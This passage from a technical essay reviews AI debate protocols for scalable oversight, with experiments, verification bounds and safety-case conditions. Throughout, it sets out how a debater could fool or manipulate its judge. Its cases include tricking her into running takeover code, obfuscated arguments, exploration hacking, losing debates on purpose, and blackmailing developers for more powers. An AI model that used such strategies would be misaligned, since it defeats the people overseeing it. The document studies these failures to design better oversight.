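People also benefited from hearing an opponent in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, which analyses 507 human judgments from five experiments. In the main debate condition, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims about a scientific or technological development, such as supersonic aircraft. Each had three turns of up to 100 words. Judges answered before and after reading the debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In consultancy, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%).

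The debate group had more room to improve because it started below the 50% expected from guessing, and 57.6% is still a poor result on questions with two possible answers. Judges' confidence was informative but far from a guarantee of accuracy. When judges reported at least 75 on a 100-point confidence scale, 74% of their judgments were correct, across the main debate condition and the groups that went on to discuss their verdicts. A speaking opponent may make a judge more accurate but still leave her far from the certainty that ideal debate requires.

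The results with Claude Sonnet 4 as judge show more clearly how an opponent can protect a judge. The model was told to start with either a true or a false general belief about each topic. With a true belief, its accuracy fell from 92% to 75% after consultancy but rose from 91% to 93% after debate. With a false belief, its accuracy rose from 11% to 21% after consultancy but fell from 13% to 8% after debate. The opponent seems to have given the judge reasons to keep its initial belief, although the model may also just have been following the instruction to hold one. Such an opponent is useful if the first agent might talk a sensible judge out of the truth, but not if the judge starts out wrong.

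Debate did worse in an experiment with harder questions. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 620 expert-level questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. Two weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, acted as judges. In debate, each strong model had to defend its original answer for up to five turns. In double consultancy, each argued without seeing the other's arguments. In disagreement resolution, the two looked for the point their disagreement depended on and could change their answers.

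| What the judge saw | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 19.6% |
| A debate | 49.2% |
| Two separate arguments | 57.0% |
| An attempt to resolve the disagreement | 62.1% |

One of the two experts was always right, so picking one at random would have been correct 50% of the time, and the judges did no better than that at deciding who had won a debate. They did better with two separate arguments than with a debate in eight of the twelve combinations of question set, experts and judge. Letting opponents respond to each other may have made the arguments harder for these judges to follow.

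We can learn little about the judges from the success of disagreement resolution. The experts reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge adopted the agreed answer in 605 of 607. Always choosing the stronger expert's original answer would have given an average accuracy of 64.6%, slightly higher than that of the whole procedure.

Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts generally follow instructions and reason reliably, and they acknowledge that a dishonest model could undermine either protocol. If the second agent in ideal debate could concede, it might concede to a false answer, and judges like these would almost always accept an answer both agents agreed on.

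Judges who were better at the questions benefited more from debate. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the experts, the weakest judge on each set of questions did 6.3 points better with disagreement resolution, while the two stronger judges did 3.7 and 2.8 points better with debate. All the judges had to choose between whole answers to expert-level questions. A judge who can't follow a dispute between experts might still be able to check one line of it, which is all she has to do in ideal debate, but this experiment didn't test that.

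## What reaches the judge and what the judge can set in motion

In ideal debate, the first agent's text goes straight to the judge, and nothing stops her from acting on it before the debate ends. A designer can restrict what she reads, what she can do until then, or both.

### Shorter messages

Irving and colleagues had the agents in stock debate make short statements, whereas the first agent's explanation in ideal debate can be any length. A length limit prevents manipulation that needs space, such as overwhelming the judge with facts. In the experiments on persuasion, AI systems lost their lead over expert debaters when the researchers limited both the length and the speed of the systems' replies.

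But a short message still gives the agent plenty of choice. There are about 10³⁵⁷ ways to fill 250 characters with letters and spaces. If only one in 10³⁰⁰ of these made sense, the agent could still choose from 10⁵⁷ messages, and a very capable agent might find one that works on the judge. It could fit a threat into 250 characters or tell a long story over several messages.

The limit on message length also means that honest arguments need more explanations. Suppose an answer rests on 64 separate facts. If a message has room for eight statements besides the implication statement, the first agent can give eight intermediate claims and then explain the disputed one with eight facts, which takes two explanations. If a message has room for only two, the agent needs six explanations. A limit on length can therefore make an answer exceed a limit on the number of explanations. Some statements, such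 as a definition with many conditions, can't be split at all.

### A format that software enforces

A program that only requires numbered statements stops very little, because each statement can contain any text. A stricter program could accept only fixed sentence patterns, such as "Record 3 gives the time as 10:00." The first agent could then mislead the judge only through its choice of facts and their order. But it could no longer make an honest argument that needs a comparison, an exception or a degree of confidence, unless the designer provided a pattern for it.

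The strictest format is a formal language that a proof assistant, a program for checking proofs, can read. This leaves almost no room for rhetoric, but somebody still has to translate the question into the formal language. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) points out that checking a formal object doesn't establish that it faithfully represents the original claim. A liar could mistranslate the question and then give a valid proof of the wrong statement. An honest agent couldn't defend most claims about medicine or history, because nobody knows how to formalise them.

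The rules must also specify what happens when a message breaks the format. If the first agent can try again, it can probe the filter without penalty. In the protocol that Zhang and colleagues propose, a malformed or overlong message ends the review, and the AI loses. An honest agent that makes a formatting mistake in 1% of its messages would lose almost 10% of ten-message debates this way. It could avoid most of these losses by running the filter program on each message before sending it.

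### Paraphrase by another model

Another model could rewrite every statement so that the judge never reads a sentence the first agent wrote. This should remove effects that depend on exact wording, such as those of a loaded phrase or a string of characters that happens to affect her strangely. It would not remove manipulative content such as threats, because a faithful paraphrase would preserve them. A paraphraser that left threats out would have to decide what is relevant, which is much harder than rewording. The paraphraser also reads the original text, so the first agent could try to manipulate it instead of the judge.

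When precise wording matters, a paraphraser can make an honest explanation false, for example by turning "at most ten" into "about ten". Suppose it makes such a mistake in 1% of statements, and a debate has ten explanations of five statements each. The chance of at least one mistake in the fifty statements is then 39%. A good second agent would point to the mistake, and the honest agent would have to defend something it never claimed.

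The first agent could approve each paraphrase before the judge sees it and ask for another version if the meaning has changed. This gives the agent back some control over the wording, but choosing among eight versions of a sentence leaves far less room for manipulation than writing the sentence.

### Only the final statement

In Harth's model, the verdict depends only on whether the judge can verify the final statement, so hiding the rest of the transcript doesn't change the verdict. In the debate about primes, the judge would read C3 and be told that P and q are whole numbers and that q is P + 1. She would not see the other hundred or so words, including anything manipulative in them.

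The first agent would still write the definitions and the final statement and choose when to stop. It could hide a manipulative passage in a definition and use the defined term in the final statement. A program that automatically includes every definition the statement refers to would then send the manipulative passage to the judge.

The judge would also be unable to tell if a term had changed meaning along the way. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) raises this problem for protocols in which people judge only the last step. A designer who hides most of the transcript therefore has more reason to include cross-examination, which can expose the change.

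This filter blocks honest arguments that end in a judgment about the evidence as a whole. Suppose a historian argues that a letter is a forgery because its style differs from forty genuine letters. The judge can check whether a certain word occurs in those forty letters, but she can't assess whether the style is out of character without reading them, in which case the filter saves her very little work.

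### Acceptance through passed checks

With each of these filters, the judge still decides by how convincing she finds what is left. Zhang and colleagues try to make persuasiveness irrelevant. In their protocol, an AI model defends a fixed claim to a human verifier, who can ask for any detail she likes. She accepts the claim only after enough checks have passed, and rejects it if a check fails or she runs out of rounds. An answer that only clarifies something can help her choose her next question, but it doesn't count as evidence.

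In the main example, the AI claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. Before the conversation starts, the organiser lists every requirement, for example that no speaker can have two sessions at once. In each round she draws one requirement at random and compares the relevant entries with fixed records. If Lee's keynote runs from 10:00 to 10:30 and Lee's panel starts at 10:15, a check of that requirement fails no matter what the AI writes.

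The protocol needs three numbers in advance:

- q is an upper limit on the probability that a false claim passes a check that the verifier carries out correctly. With J requirements, at least one of which fails, q = 1 − 1/J.
- c is a lower limit on the probability that she carries out a check correctly.
- a is a lower limit on the probability that an honest AI gives an adequate answer.

A false claim fails a check whenever the check exposes the error and the judge carries it out correctly, so a false claim passes each check with probability at most r = 1 − c(1 − q). The judge starts with an evidence value of 1 and multiplies it by 1/r after every passed check. She accepts the claim once the value reaches 1/δ, where δ is the risk she is willing to take of accepting a false claim.

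Zhang and colleagues prove two bounds. A false claim has at most probability δ of ever being accepted, however the AI adapts its answers. A true claim that needs n passed checks has at least probability (ac)ⁿ of being accepted if the AI is honest and the round limit allows n checks. (Their version lets these numbers differ between rounds.)

The bound for false claims follows from the evidence value. After each check, the value either grows by the factor 1/r, with probability at most r, or drops to zero, so its expected value never rises above 1. The chance that it reaches 1/δ is therefore at most δ, because a greater chance would make its expected value at that point greater than 1.

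More checks make false claims less likely to succeed, but they also give true claims more chances to fail. In another example, the AI claims that the product of matrices A and B is C. The verifier can do the whole multiplication, or she can pick a random vector x of zeros and ones and compare A(Bx) with Cx. A wrong answer passes this shorter check at most half the time.

| Review | False claim accepted, at most | True claim accepted, at least |
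|---|---|---|
| Required | 5% | 90% |
| One full multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five random checks | 3.3% | 91.1% |

The five short checks meet both targets, but the full multiplication misses one, even though it would be exact if nobody made mistakes. Zhang and colleagues chose the figures for human reliability to illustrate the mathematics and did not measure them. The full multiplication would also meet both targets under a different assumption about how hard it is.

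Without an opponent, the organiser needs more than 300 passed checks under this schedule when there are 100 requirements, δ = 5% and c = 90%. The guaranteed chance that a true claim passes them all is practically zero.

A second agent that wants to win would point out the conflict, so one check would reject a false schedule 90% of the time. If two people checked it independently and both had to approve, a false schedule would pass at most 1% of the time and a true one at least 81% of the time. Random checks are slower, but they work even if the second agent is colluding with the first. A designer could use both targeted and random checks, because Zhang and colleagues let the verifier follow up on the conversation in some rounds, as long as she keeps a fixed probability of checking at random.

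### What the two bounds assume about manipulation

In this model, a manipulated verifier is one who carries out her check incorrectly. The guarantee therefore depends on c, which must hold after every possible conversation and against every AI, so an average success rate from ordinary users would not be enough. Zhang and colleagues stress that "every AI" includes one whose answers are accurate but make the check harder.

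If c is too high, the guarantee fails without any visible sign. Suppose the verifier makes five checks, each with q = 50%, and assumes she carries out 99% of them correctly. She calculates that a false claim has at most a 3% chance of passing all five. If the AI confuses her so badly that she carries out only half correctly, the chance can be as high as 24%. The protocol expresses the worry about wireheading as a number that someone could in principle measure, but it doesn't provide a way to measure it against a superhuman AI.

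Their simulations use AI models on both sides and leave out the prescribed checks, so they cannot test the bounds. They give some idea of how well a weaker model can question a stronger one. Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6 about its answers to 198 difficult science questions. Haiku accepted 67% of the correct initial answers and 15% of the wrong ones unchanged. When the researchers told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer, Haiku accepted it in 6% of cases, or 9% when they also told Sonnet that it was facing a smaller model and should be convincing.

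On a harder set of questions, Haiku accepted 25% of the true answers and 32% of the false ones. Asking questions evidently doesn't help a verifier much if it can't check the replies.

The protocol also requires claims that are definitely true or false, and checks with a known chance of exposing an error, so it has little to offer a judge who has to compare two economic policies. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) found that a correct verdict does not determine what else a transcript conveys, so the transcript can still influence her in other ways even when every verdict is right.

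### A judge who can act for a debater

In *The “AI Debate” Debate*, the AI safety researcher Michael Cohen argues that each debater has an incentive to trick the human judge, before the debate ends, into running code that takes over the world, replaces her and settles the debate in that debater's favour. The trick can work even if she doesn't believe a false answer to the question, because she only has to do something the debater wants, perhaps for a reason that seems unrelated to who wins.

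Cohen isn't very reassured by the presence of an opponent. He thinks that if both debaters push the operator in dangerous directions, she is almost as likely to end up trusting one of them as she would be to trust a single agent. He compares them to two basketball players shooting at the same hoop from opposite sides. Their balls may collide a few times, but if both keep shooting, one of them will probably score. In ideal debate, the second agent can't write to the judge, so she faces one attacker instead of two, but no other participant can warn her in words about the first agent.

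### Episode length and starting small

To see how dangerous a debate might be, Cohen first considers a single superintelligent chatbot. It prints one word at a time, and after each word the operator types a reply, which may be empty. The chatbot tries to maximise some function of the next N replies. If N is 1, Cohen is fairly sure that it will never construct an existentially dangerous argument. If N is a million, he thinks it would very likely take over the world to control the replies, and he doesn't rule this out even if N is a thousand. He offers no calculation to support these intuitions.

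One commenter doubted that N = 1 was safe, because a chatbot might think there was a small chance that the programmers were about to go on holiday, leaving it a month to arrange the next reply. It could then write a message that worked almost as well as an ordinary one and also prepared for that case. Cohen answered that it could hardly do this in one word. The commenter had imagined an agent that could write as much as it liked before each reply. He or she agreed that a chatbot limited to one word was probably safe but "totally useless", and Cohen agreed that it would be useless.

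This exchange matters for ideal debate because the judge replies only once, at the end. Even a million-word debate has N = 1 if N counts replies. Cohen relies on how much the agent can write before the episode ends, so limiting the number of explanations offers little protection unless their length is limited too. The debate about primes took about a hundred words, well below the thousand at which he starts to worry. Most debates about important questions would probably be longer.

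Cohen suggests starting with very short episodes and slowly lengthening them until the debates just begin to be useful. He calls this the tiptoe approach and admits that it "leaves something to be desired". A length that is safe for one topic may be dangerous for another, and he singles out debates about how to stop bad actors from deploying dangerous AI as particularly risky.

Starting small works only if debates become useful before they become dangerous, and an experimenter may not find out where the danger begins until she reaches it. The approach is at least possible in a game with a maximum length, but ideal debate has no maximum length.

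### The replies to Cohen

Cohen thought that if a debate poses no existential risk, researchers can simply try it and improve the judging if it turns out badly. Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of stock debate, disagreed, partly because research at this stage is supposed to find out which approaches might work, so whether debate gives useful answers matters as much as whether it is safe. Cohen accepted this point.

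Christiano's other reason was that debate probably can't be safe unless it is also competitive, meaning that its honest answers are about as good as those a malicious AI could produce. People need such answers to keep malicious systems under control. He added that if an AI in the laboratory could easily kill its operator to win a debate, somebody else's AI would probably have killed her for her money already.

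Cohen thought this argument proved too much, because safety research aims to find ways of using systems that would be lethal if used carelessly. He expected the leading one or two projects to be months, perhaps more than a year, ahead of everyone else, which would give them time to control their own AI. After someone objected that many people would have very valuable systems long before then, he became less confident and suggested preparing for both possibilities.

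They also disagreed about what keeps a debater in check. Christiano wanted an overseer capable enough to understand what a treacherous agent is doing, and thought a "totally sanitized" environment would be harder to maintain. Cohen considered it critically dangerous to run two agents that would both kill him if they could. Christiano's position makes sense if the second agent is competent and on the judge's side, but then the debate's safety depends on something the rules can't guarantee. Cohen's approach doesn't require a well-meaning debater, but the limits on the episode must hold.

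### Isolating the judge

Cohen proposes putting the human moderator in a box and ending the debate when she leaves it. The usual way of boxing an AI leaves a large gap, because the AI can talk to a person who is free to act. If that person is in the box too, a debater has no reason to persuade her to go out and run some code, because the debate would be over and the result fixed before she could run it.

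This addresses the danger Cohen describes, provided the debaters care only about winning this debate and the box really cuts her off. The first agent can still delude her about the final statement, because she can give a false verdict from inside the box. The box also doesn't make her safe after she leaves. An agent's arguments may influence what she does later even if it cares only about the verdict and has no reason to influence her beyond that. If it does care about later events, it only has to plant an idea that she will act on after leaving.

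Isolation also makes some statements harder to verify, because the judge can't look up a source or ask a colleague. Anything she may need has to be in the box before the debate begins. Isolation therefore shrinks the set D of answers that an honest first agent can defend.

The box must also be compatible with the rule for ending the game. If only the first agent can end the game, it can keep the judge inside indefinitely. She must therefore be able to leave, and the rules must specify who wins if she leaves without giving a verdict. This can safely count as a loss for the first agent as long as the second agent can only point. If the second agent could speak, it would have a reason to frighten her into leaving.

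### Four conditions from a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for a slightly superhuman AI that a company trains through debate and uses for its own AI research. One copy of the system advises the developers but can't run code. Another does research in a datacentre with no outside connection. It works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre.

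The argument depends on four conditions that have to do with the agents' training and surroundings.

The low-stakes condition requires that a few bad decisions cannot do much damage. If ρ is the most damage one decision can do and k is the number of decisions before the next round of training, ρk has to be small compared with everything at stake. Over T decisions, the total loss is of the order of ρk√T + ρεT, where ε is the error rate that remains after training. As T grows, the first term shrinks per decision, but the second stays at ρε.

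After deployment, the developers keep holding debates about the system's answers and actions, and retrain it on the results every k steps. This continued online training is meant to stop the system's behaviour from drifting and to correct an agent that behaved well only during training.

The researching copy works in a secured datacentre and, unless it escapes, can affect the world only through what leaves the datacentre. A separate checking model debates the finished paper several times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time. Resetting the datacentre makes it harder to carry out a plan over several runs.

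Full exploration requires that training not overlook strategies that would earn much more reward. A debater might avoid trying a strong counterargument to keep training from reinforcing it. This is called exploration hacking. One possible test compares the debater with the best of many attempts by a trusted model. Buhl and colleagues do not know how to robustly guarantee full exploration and regard this as a major gap.

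Whether stakes are low depends on how errors are spread across runs, as well as on how many there are. Suppose each run contains 1,000 actions, 0.1% of actions are bad, and it takes ten bad actions to sabotage a paper. If the errors are independent, sabotage occurs in about one run in nine million. But the same error rate is compatible with ten bad actions in every tenth run and none in the others. Buhl and colleagues therefore assume that every error does as much harm as it can, and rely on the resets to keep errors in different runs from adding up. They acknowledge that copies of the same system might coordinate without communicating.

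### Wireheading and motives beyond one game

The four conditions do much more about an agent with motives beyond the game than about a judge who can be fooled.

| Condition | If the judge can be fooled | If an agent has motives beyond one game |
|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | A false verdict does less damage | A few hostile actions achieve little |
| Online training | Training rewards whatever fooled her | Training corrects hostile behaviour that the debates expose |
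| Secured environment | A false verdict has fewer consequences | The agent has fewer ways to get what it wants |
| Full exploration | Training is more likely to find manipulative strategies | A second agent that loses on purpose is easier to detect |

Full exploration can be harmful if the judge is unreliable. A debater that has tried everything will have tried manipulating the judge, and if that wins, training will reinforce it. Buhl and colleagues note more generally that more exploration doesn't necessarily help when the reward is bad.

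They therefore need a separate claim that human judgments are free of large systematic errors, and expect this to be one of the hardest parts to establish. They suggest giving judges better tools, selecting judges carefully, and letting debaters block kinds of claims that people tend to get wrong. Blocking such claims would reduce D again, because honest agents couldn't use them either. In their sketch, a model that imitates human judges decides the debates. This model can't act outside the debate to run code for a debater, though it may share people's mistakes.

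The copy that advises the developers still talks to people who can act. It might persuade or blackmail them into giving it more powers, which is close to what Cohen feared. Buhl and colleagues propose logging and monitoring these conversations, but they leave it to separate work to argue that this copy is safe.

Motives beyond the game are a different kind of problem, because the rules can only decide who wins. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a defeat −1, and the second agent cares about this payoff but can gain something worth 3 to it by letting a false answer through. It will then lose on purpose, whatever the ending rule and whether it can only point or may also speak. A larger prize might prevent this, but not if the agent doesn't care about the prize. Developers use the reward as a number to adjust a model, and nothing guarantees that the model will come to value it.

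If full exploration were guaranteed, the developers would not need to know what the agent wants. If it kept losing debates it could have won, they could detect the missing reward and train it further. The other conditions limit what it can do in the meantime. But Buhl and colleagues assume that the system is not extremely superhuman, and they think the low-stakes condition probably won't hold for the most dangerous systems. The first agent in ideal debate is as powerful as an agent can be, so their safety case would not cover it even if every gap were closed.

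## Protocols for debaters of limited power

The second agent in ideal debate always knows which statement to point at, because it can search every possible explanation. A real agent can't search them all, so it may know that an answer is wrong and still be unable to find the false step in the argument for it. The false answer can then win even if nobody manipulates the judge.

### Obfuscated arguments

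Barnes and Christiano described this problem in *Debate update* in 2020, after further experiments with people debating physics questions. They had found ways to deal with evasive and ambiguous debaters, but a dishonest debater could often still build what they call an obfuscated argument. This is a long argument with only a few false steps, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is false but neither knows where the false steps are.

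Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. It is the product of two primes so large that no known method could find them in a reasonable time. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. Suppose the first agent in ideal debate nevertheless claims that it is prime. Any number that isn't prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so the agent splits the range from 2 to the square root in half and claims that neither half contains a factor. One of these claims is false. The first agent then splits whichever half the second agent points at.

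A second agent that always chose the right half would reach the smaller factor after about 1,024 choices, so it would have factored RSA-2048. An agent that can't factor it has to guess, and its chance of ending at the factor is about 1 in 2¹⁰²⁴. It will almost certainly end at a number that doesn't divide RSA-2048. The judge can verify that with a computer, so the first agent wins with a false answer.

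An honest first agent would also win, by explaining why the quick test is reliable. Ideal debate with limited agents can therefore accept both a true answer and a false one. It is complete for any answer the first agent can explain, but it is not sound.

If the judge rejected any long argument that the second agent says must contain a mistake somewhere, the second agent could get honest arguments rejected too. Every step in an honest argument is correct, but so is almost every step in an obfuscated one. To tell them apart, the second agent would have to check enough steps to find a rare mistake.

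Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA example itself would cause trouble, because an honest debater could explain to the judge that factors are hard to find, so failing to find one proves little. In their physics debates, the judge had no such clue. They describe how to build obfuscated arguments in such debates. The debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, then argues that the sub-claim is true and supports the answer. After repeating this many times, a debater with a wrong answer has assumed several false things that sound reasonable, which it can use to defend almost anything.

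Honest arguments about the same questions were long and fragile too. Two of them had around 30 statements with less than half of the argument written out. The honest debater could often win at the end of a branch only if the judge was at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano think is probably unreasonable.

Expertise doesn't necessarily help the honest debater. An expert's long experience with similar cases may justify 90% confidence, but it may not help her find the flaw in an argument built from different concepts. She also can't always turn that experience into steps that a layperson can check.

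Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument only if checking random steps would reveal a mistake. The argument must therefore be small, or robust enough that only many mistakes could make its conclusion false. They believe many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument. Later protocols are still designed to make as much use as possible of these two conditions.

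### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires the whole argument to be written out. Everyone first agrees on a procedure for the task, made up of steps that a person could judge. The basic game then resembles the one about circuits, with steps in place of gates. Alice carries out the procedure and writes down every step, and Bob points to one he thinks is wrong. The judge checks that step, reading only the earlier steps it depends on, and Alice wins if it is correct.

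Alice breaks the problem down, and Bob both selects the step and ends the debate. He can find a mistake without special insight by carrying out the procedure himself and comparing his results with Alice's. For a procedure of T steps, each honest debater needs computing time on the order of T log T, while the number of questions for the judge does not depend on T. The honest side always wins this version, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

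Unlike in ideal debate, Bob's power to end the debate does no harm here, because Alice has already broken everything down into steps the judge can handle.

The procedure may also include questions on which people disagree. Suppose a researcher asks for a review of the studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, leaving out any study with clear methodological flaws. People can differ on whether a flaw is clear, so Alice gives a probability, say 75%, that a person would find a clear flaw in a particular study. Alice and Bob then each supply a random number between 0 and 1, and the fractional part of their sum decides whether the procedure continues as if the answer were yes or no. As long as one of them chooses at random, the other can't influence the result.

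Bob can abort after any step. If he does, several people judge the disputed question, and Alice wins if the share who say yes is close enough to her probability. If Bob never aborts, the last step determines the verdict. During training, people judge only the disputed steps. After training, no human judge takes part, and users trust Alice's answer as long as Bob doesn't object.

Small errors in many probabilities could add up, so the theorem requires a procedure that isn't too sensitive to them. If all the probabilities change by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer must change by at most K points. Alice then wins with probability at least 60% if the correct answer is yes and at most 40% if it is no, provided the honest side follows the protocol. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result widens the gap.

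The number of human judgments grows with K² but not with the length of the procedure. Even with K = 1, the formula in the published protocol requires about 20 million judgments of a single disputed step. Such constants are often much larger than necessary, but they show that a constant number of judgments isn't necessarily a practical number.

A more basic limit is that Alice has to write out an argument in steps people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers an AI system that has learned shortcuts people can't assess. Suppose it solves a problem using 1,000 of these shortcuts, and each would take 1,000 simpler steps to justify. The full transcript would then have a million steps. If Alice instead wrote down the 1,000 shortcuts, let Bob point at one, and justified only that one, she would write 2,000 steps.

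But this brings back obfuscated arguments. If there are shortcuts whose results neither debater can check directly, Alice can give 1,000 results, exactly one of them wrong, without either debater knowing which. Bob would have to work through all the justifications to find it. The post suggests letting Bob challenge Alice with similar problems in which he has planted the solution, so that she has to show she can solve problems of this kind. This works only in some cases.

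### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) returns to breaking the argument down one level at a time. Bob no longer has to find the flaw, only to say how likely each sub-claim is to be true. Alice then has to show that he has misjudged one of them.

Suppose Alice supports a false claim with ten sub-claims, exactly one of which is false, and nobody knows which. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be false, so he rejects the whole claim but gives each sub-claim a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true sub-claim, for which his estimate is only 10 percentage points too low. If she hides a flaw in the same way at the next level, his error there is about one percentage point. Alice's reward depends on the size of his errors, so obfuscation gains her very little.

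The protocol works as follows. (ρ is a number that limits how sensitive an argument may be.)

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob estimates the probability that the correct answer is yes. Alice receives a small initial reward if a random draw from Bob's estimate agrees with her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest estimate is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the claim down into a fixed number q of sub-claims.
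3. Bob gives a probability for every possible combination of true and false sub-claims.
4. The protocol draws one combination at random from Bob's probabilities and works out what it implies for the claim. On average, Alice gains if this differs from his earlier estimate in the direction she named and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. Alice selects one sub-claim for the next round.
6. After a fixed number of rounds, a human judgment takes the place of Bob's probabilities, and Alice gains or loses according to how far his last estimate was from it.

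Alice therefore both decomposes and selects, and neither debater controls the ending. The rewards grow by a factor of ρ each round. With ρ = 4 and three rounds before the final judgment, their weights are 1/64, 1/16, 1/4 and finally 1. If Bob lies about a true claim, he must eventually contradict his earlier estimate or face the human judgment. The increasing weights ensure that an honest Alice then gains more than she has lost so far.

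This argument fails if Bob can spread a large error over many sub-claims. Suppose Alice has an honest proof with 100 steps, all of which must be correct. Bob can claim that exactly one is wrong and give each step a 99% chance of being correct. The proof is correct, but Alice can only show that his estimate for any one step is off by one percentage point. The protocol can't distinguish her proof from an obfuscated argument with the same structure, so it rejects both.

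Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the breakdown of a claim to be stable, meaning that if each sub-claim's truth value is wrong with probability at most ε, the result for the main claim is wrong with probability at most ρε. The 100-step proof meets this condition only if ρ is at least 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step can make the conclusion certain to be wrong. An honest Alice needs a stable way to break down her claim and must be able to answer all the sub-claims. Bob's protection against a dishonest Alice doesn't depend on stability.

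Under these conditions, an honest Alice has an expected reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where d is the number of levels. For any Alice, some Bob can limit her average reward to the share of questions she answers correctly, divided by ρᵈ⁺¹, plus a small error η. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, training has to detect the small difference between an Alice who is always right, who can expect at least 0.0039, and one who is right 70% of the time, who gets at most about 0.0027 plus η against such a Bob.

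The guarantee against lying holds only on average over many questions, so Bob may be badly wrong about a particular one. His strategy also depends on Alice's. The proof uses a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then chooses the best reply. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend training Bob several times for every update to Alice, so that he can adapt.

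The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists but gives no practical way to find him. The construction starts with arbitrary probabilities and corrects them wherever Alice could tell them apart from the truth, which requires knowing the true answers. The resulting Bob is reasonably small compared with Alice only if there are few sub-claims, because the bound on his size contains the factor 2 to the power of 3q, where q is the number of sub-claims. This factor is 512 for three sub-claims and about a billion for ten.

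An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because its definition of stability used conditional probabilities. Chen, Li and Xun, three of the paper's authors, found and fixed the error. They also co-authored the next protocol, which has a similar condition but much stronger guarantees.

### A limit on sensitivity

Li and colleagues propose FBS debate, named after fractional block sensitivity, a measure of how easily a few errors can overturn a result. Bob chooses the next sub-claim, as in ideal debate, but he doesn't have to know which one is false.

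The debaters agree beforehand on a rule for combining sub-claims, a depth d and a limit ρ on sensitivity.

1. Alice answers the question.
2. She breaks the current claim down into sub-claims and says whether each is true. If her answers don't yield the claim under the agreed rule, she loses.
3. Bob calculates how sensitive the result is to errors in these answers. If the sensitivity is above ρ, he objects and Alice loses immediately. Otherwise he selects a sub-claim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate returns to step 2.
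4. After d levels, the human judges the sub-claim that Bob selected last. Alice wins if the judgment agrees with her answer.

For example, suppose a claim about a statistical method counts as true if most of 99 published papers are sound and support it. Alice says that 66 of them, or two thirds, do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Even if Bob doesn't know which papers are bad, he can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a 17/66 chance, slightly more than 1/4, of finding one she is wrong about.

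If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, one false paper among them is enough to overturn the majority. Bob, choosing at random, might then find it only once in 50 attempts.

| Papers that Alice says support the claim | False ones among them if the claim is false, at least | Chance that one random pick finds a false one, at least | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 60 | 11 | 18% | 5.5 |
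| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 75 | 26 | 35% | 2.9 |
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |

With a limit of ρ = 4, Bob may object to any claim of 65 papers or fewer. This saves him from searching for a single mistake, but it hurts an honest Alice. If exactly 60 papers support the claim, the claim is true, but she still can't defend it this way.

For other rules, Bob finds the sensitivity by giving each sub-claim a weight. He makes the total weight as small as possible while ensuring that any set of errors that would overturn the result has a weight of at least 1. This smallest total is the fractional block sensitivity. In the example with 66 papers, it takes 17 errors to overturn the majority, so each paper gets a weight of 1/17 and the total is 66/17, or about 3.9. Bob then picks a sub-claim at random, with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's claim is false, her errors overturn the result, so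 they have a weight of at least 1 out of a total of at most ρ. Bob therefore has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking one of them.

Bob's objection resembles the alarm a second agent might raise about manipulation, but anyone can repeat his calculation, so he gains nothing by objecting without cause.

The explanations in ideal debate do very badly by this measure. Every statement in them has to be true, so each needs a weight of 1. The sensitivity of an explanation therefore equals its number of statements, and one with 99 statements has a sensitivity of 99. For arguments of this kind, choosing statements at random is hardly better than going through all of them.

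Li and colleagues' guarantees hold for every question, not just on average. Completeness requires that Alice can solve the sub-claims and find a decomposition within the limit. For soundness, Bob can follow the same instructions against any Alice, whereas in prover-estimator debate he must adapt to her strategy.

### The price of random checks

The judge can see a lie in the original answer only if Bob finds a false sub-claim at every level. If he does so with probability at least 1/ρ at each level, the judge receives a false sub-claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ after d levels. With ρ = 4 and three levels, this is 1 in 64. One debate is therefore weak evidence, and the debaters have to repeat it about ρᵈ times, or somewhat more to make the risk of missing a lie very small.

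| Levels (with ρ = 4) | Chance of catching a lie in one debate, at least | Debates needed to catch it with 95% probability | Statements at the lowest level with 99 sub-claims each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 4 | 11 | 99 |
| 3 | 1 in 64 | 191 | 970,299 |
| 5 | 1 in 1,024 | 3,067 | about 9.5 billion |

The random checks take far less work than reading everything, but their number still grows quickly with depth. Ideal debate avoids this growth because its second agent always finds the false statement.

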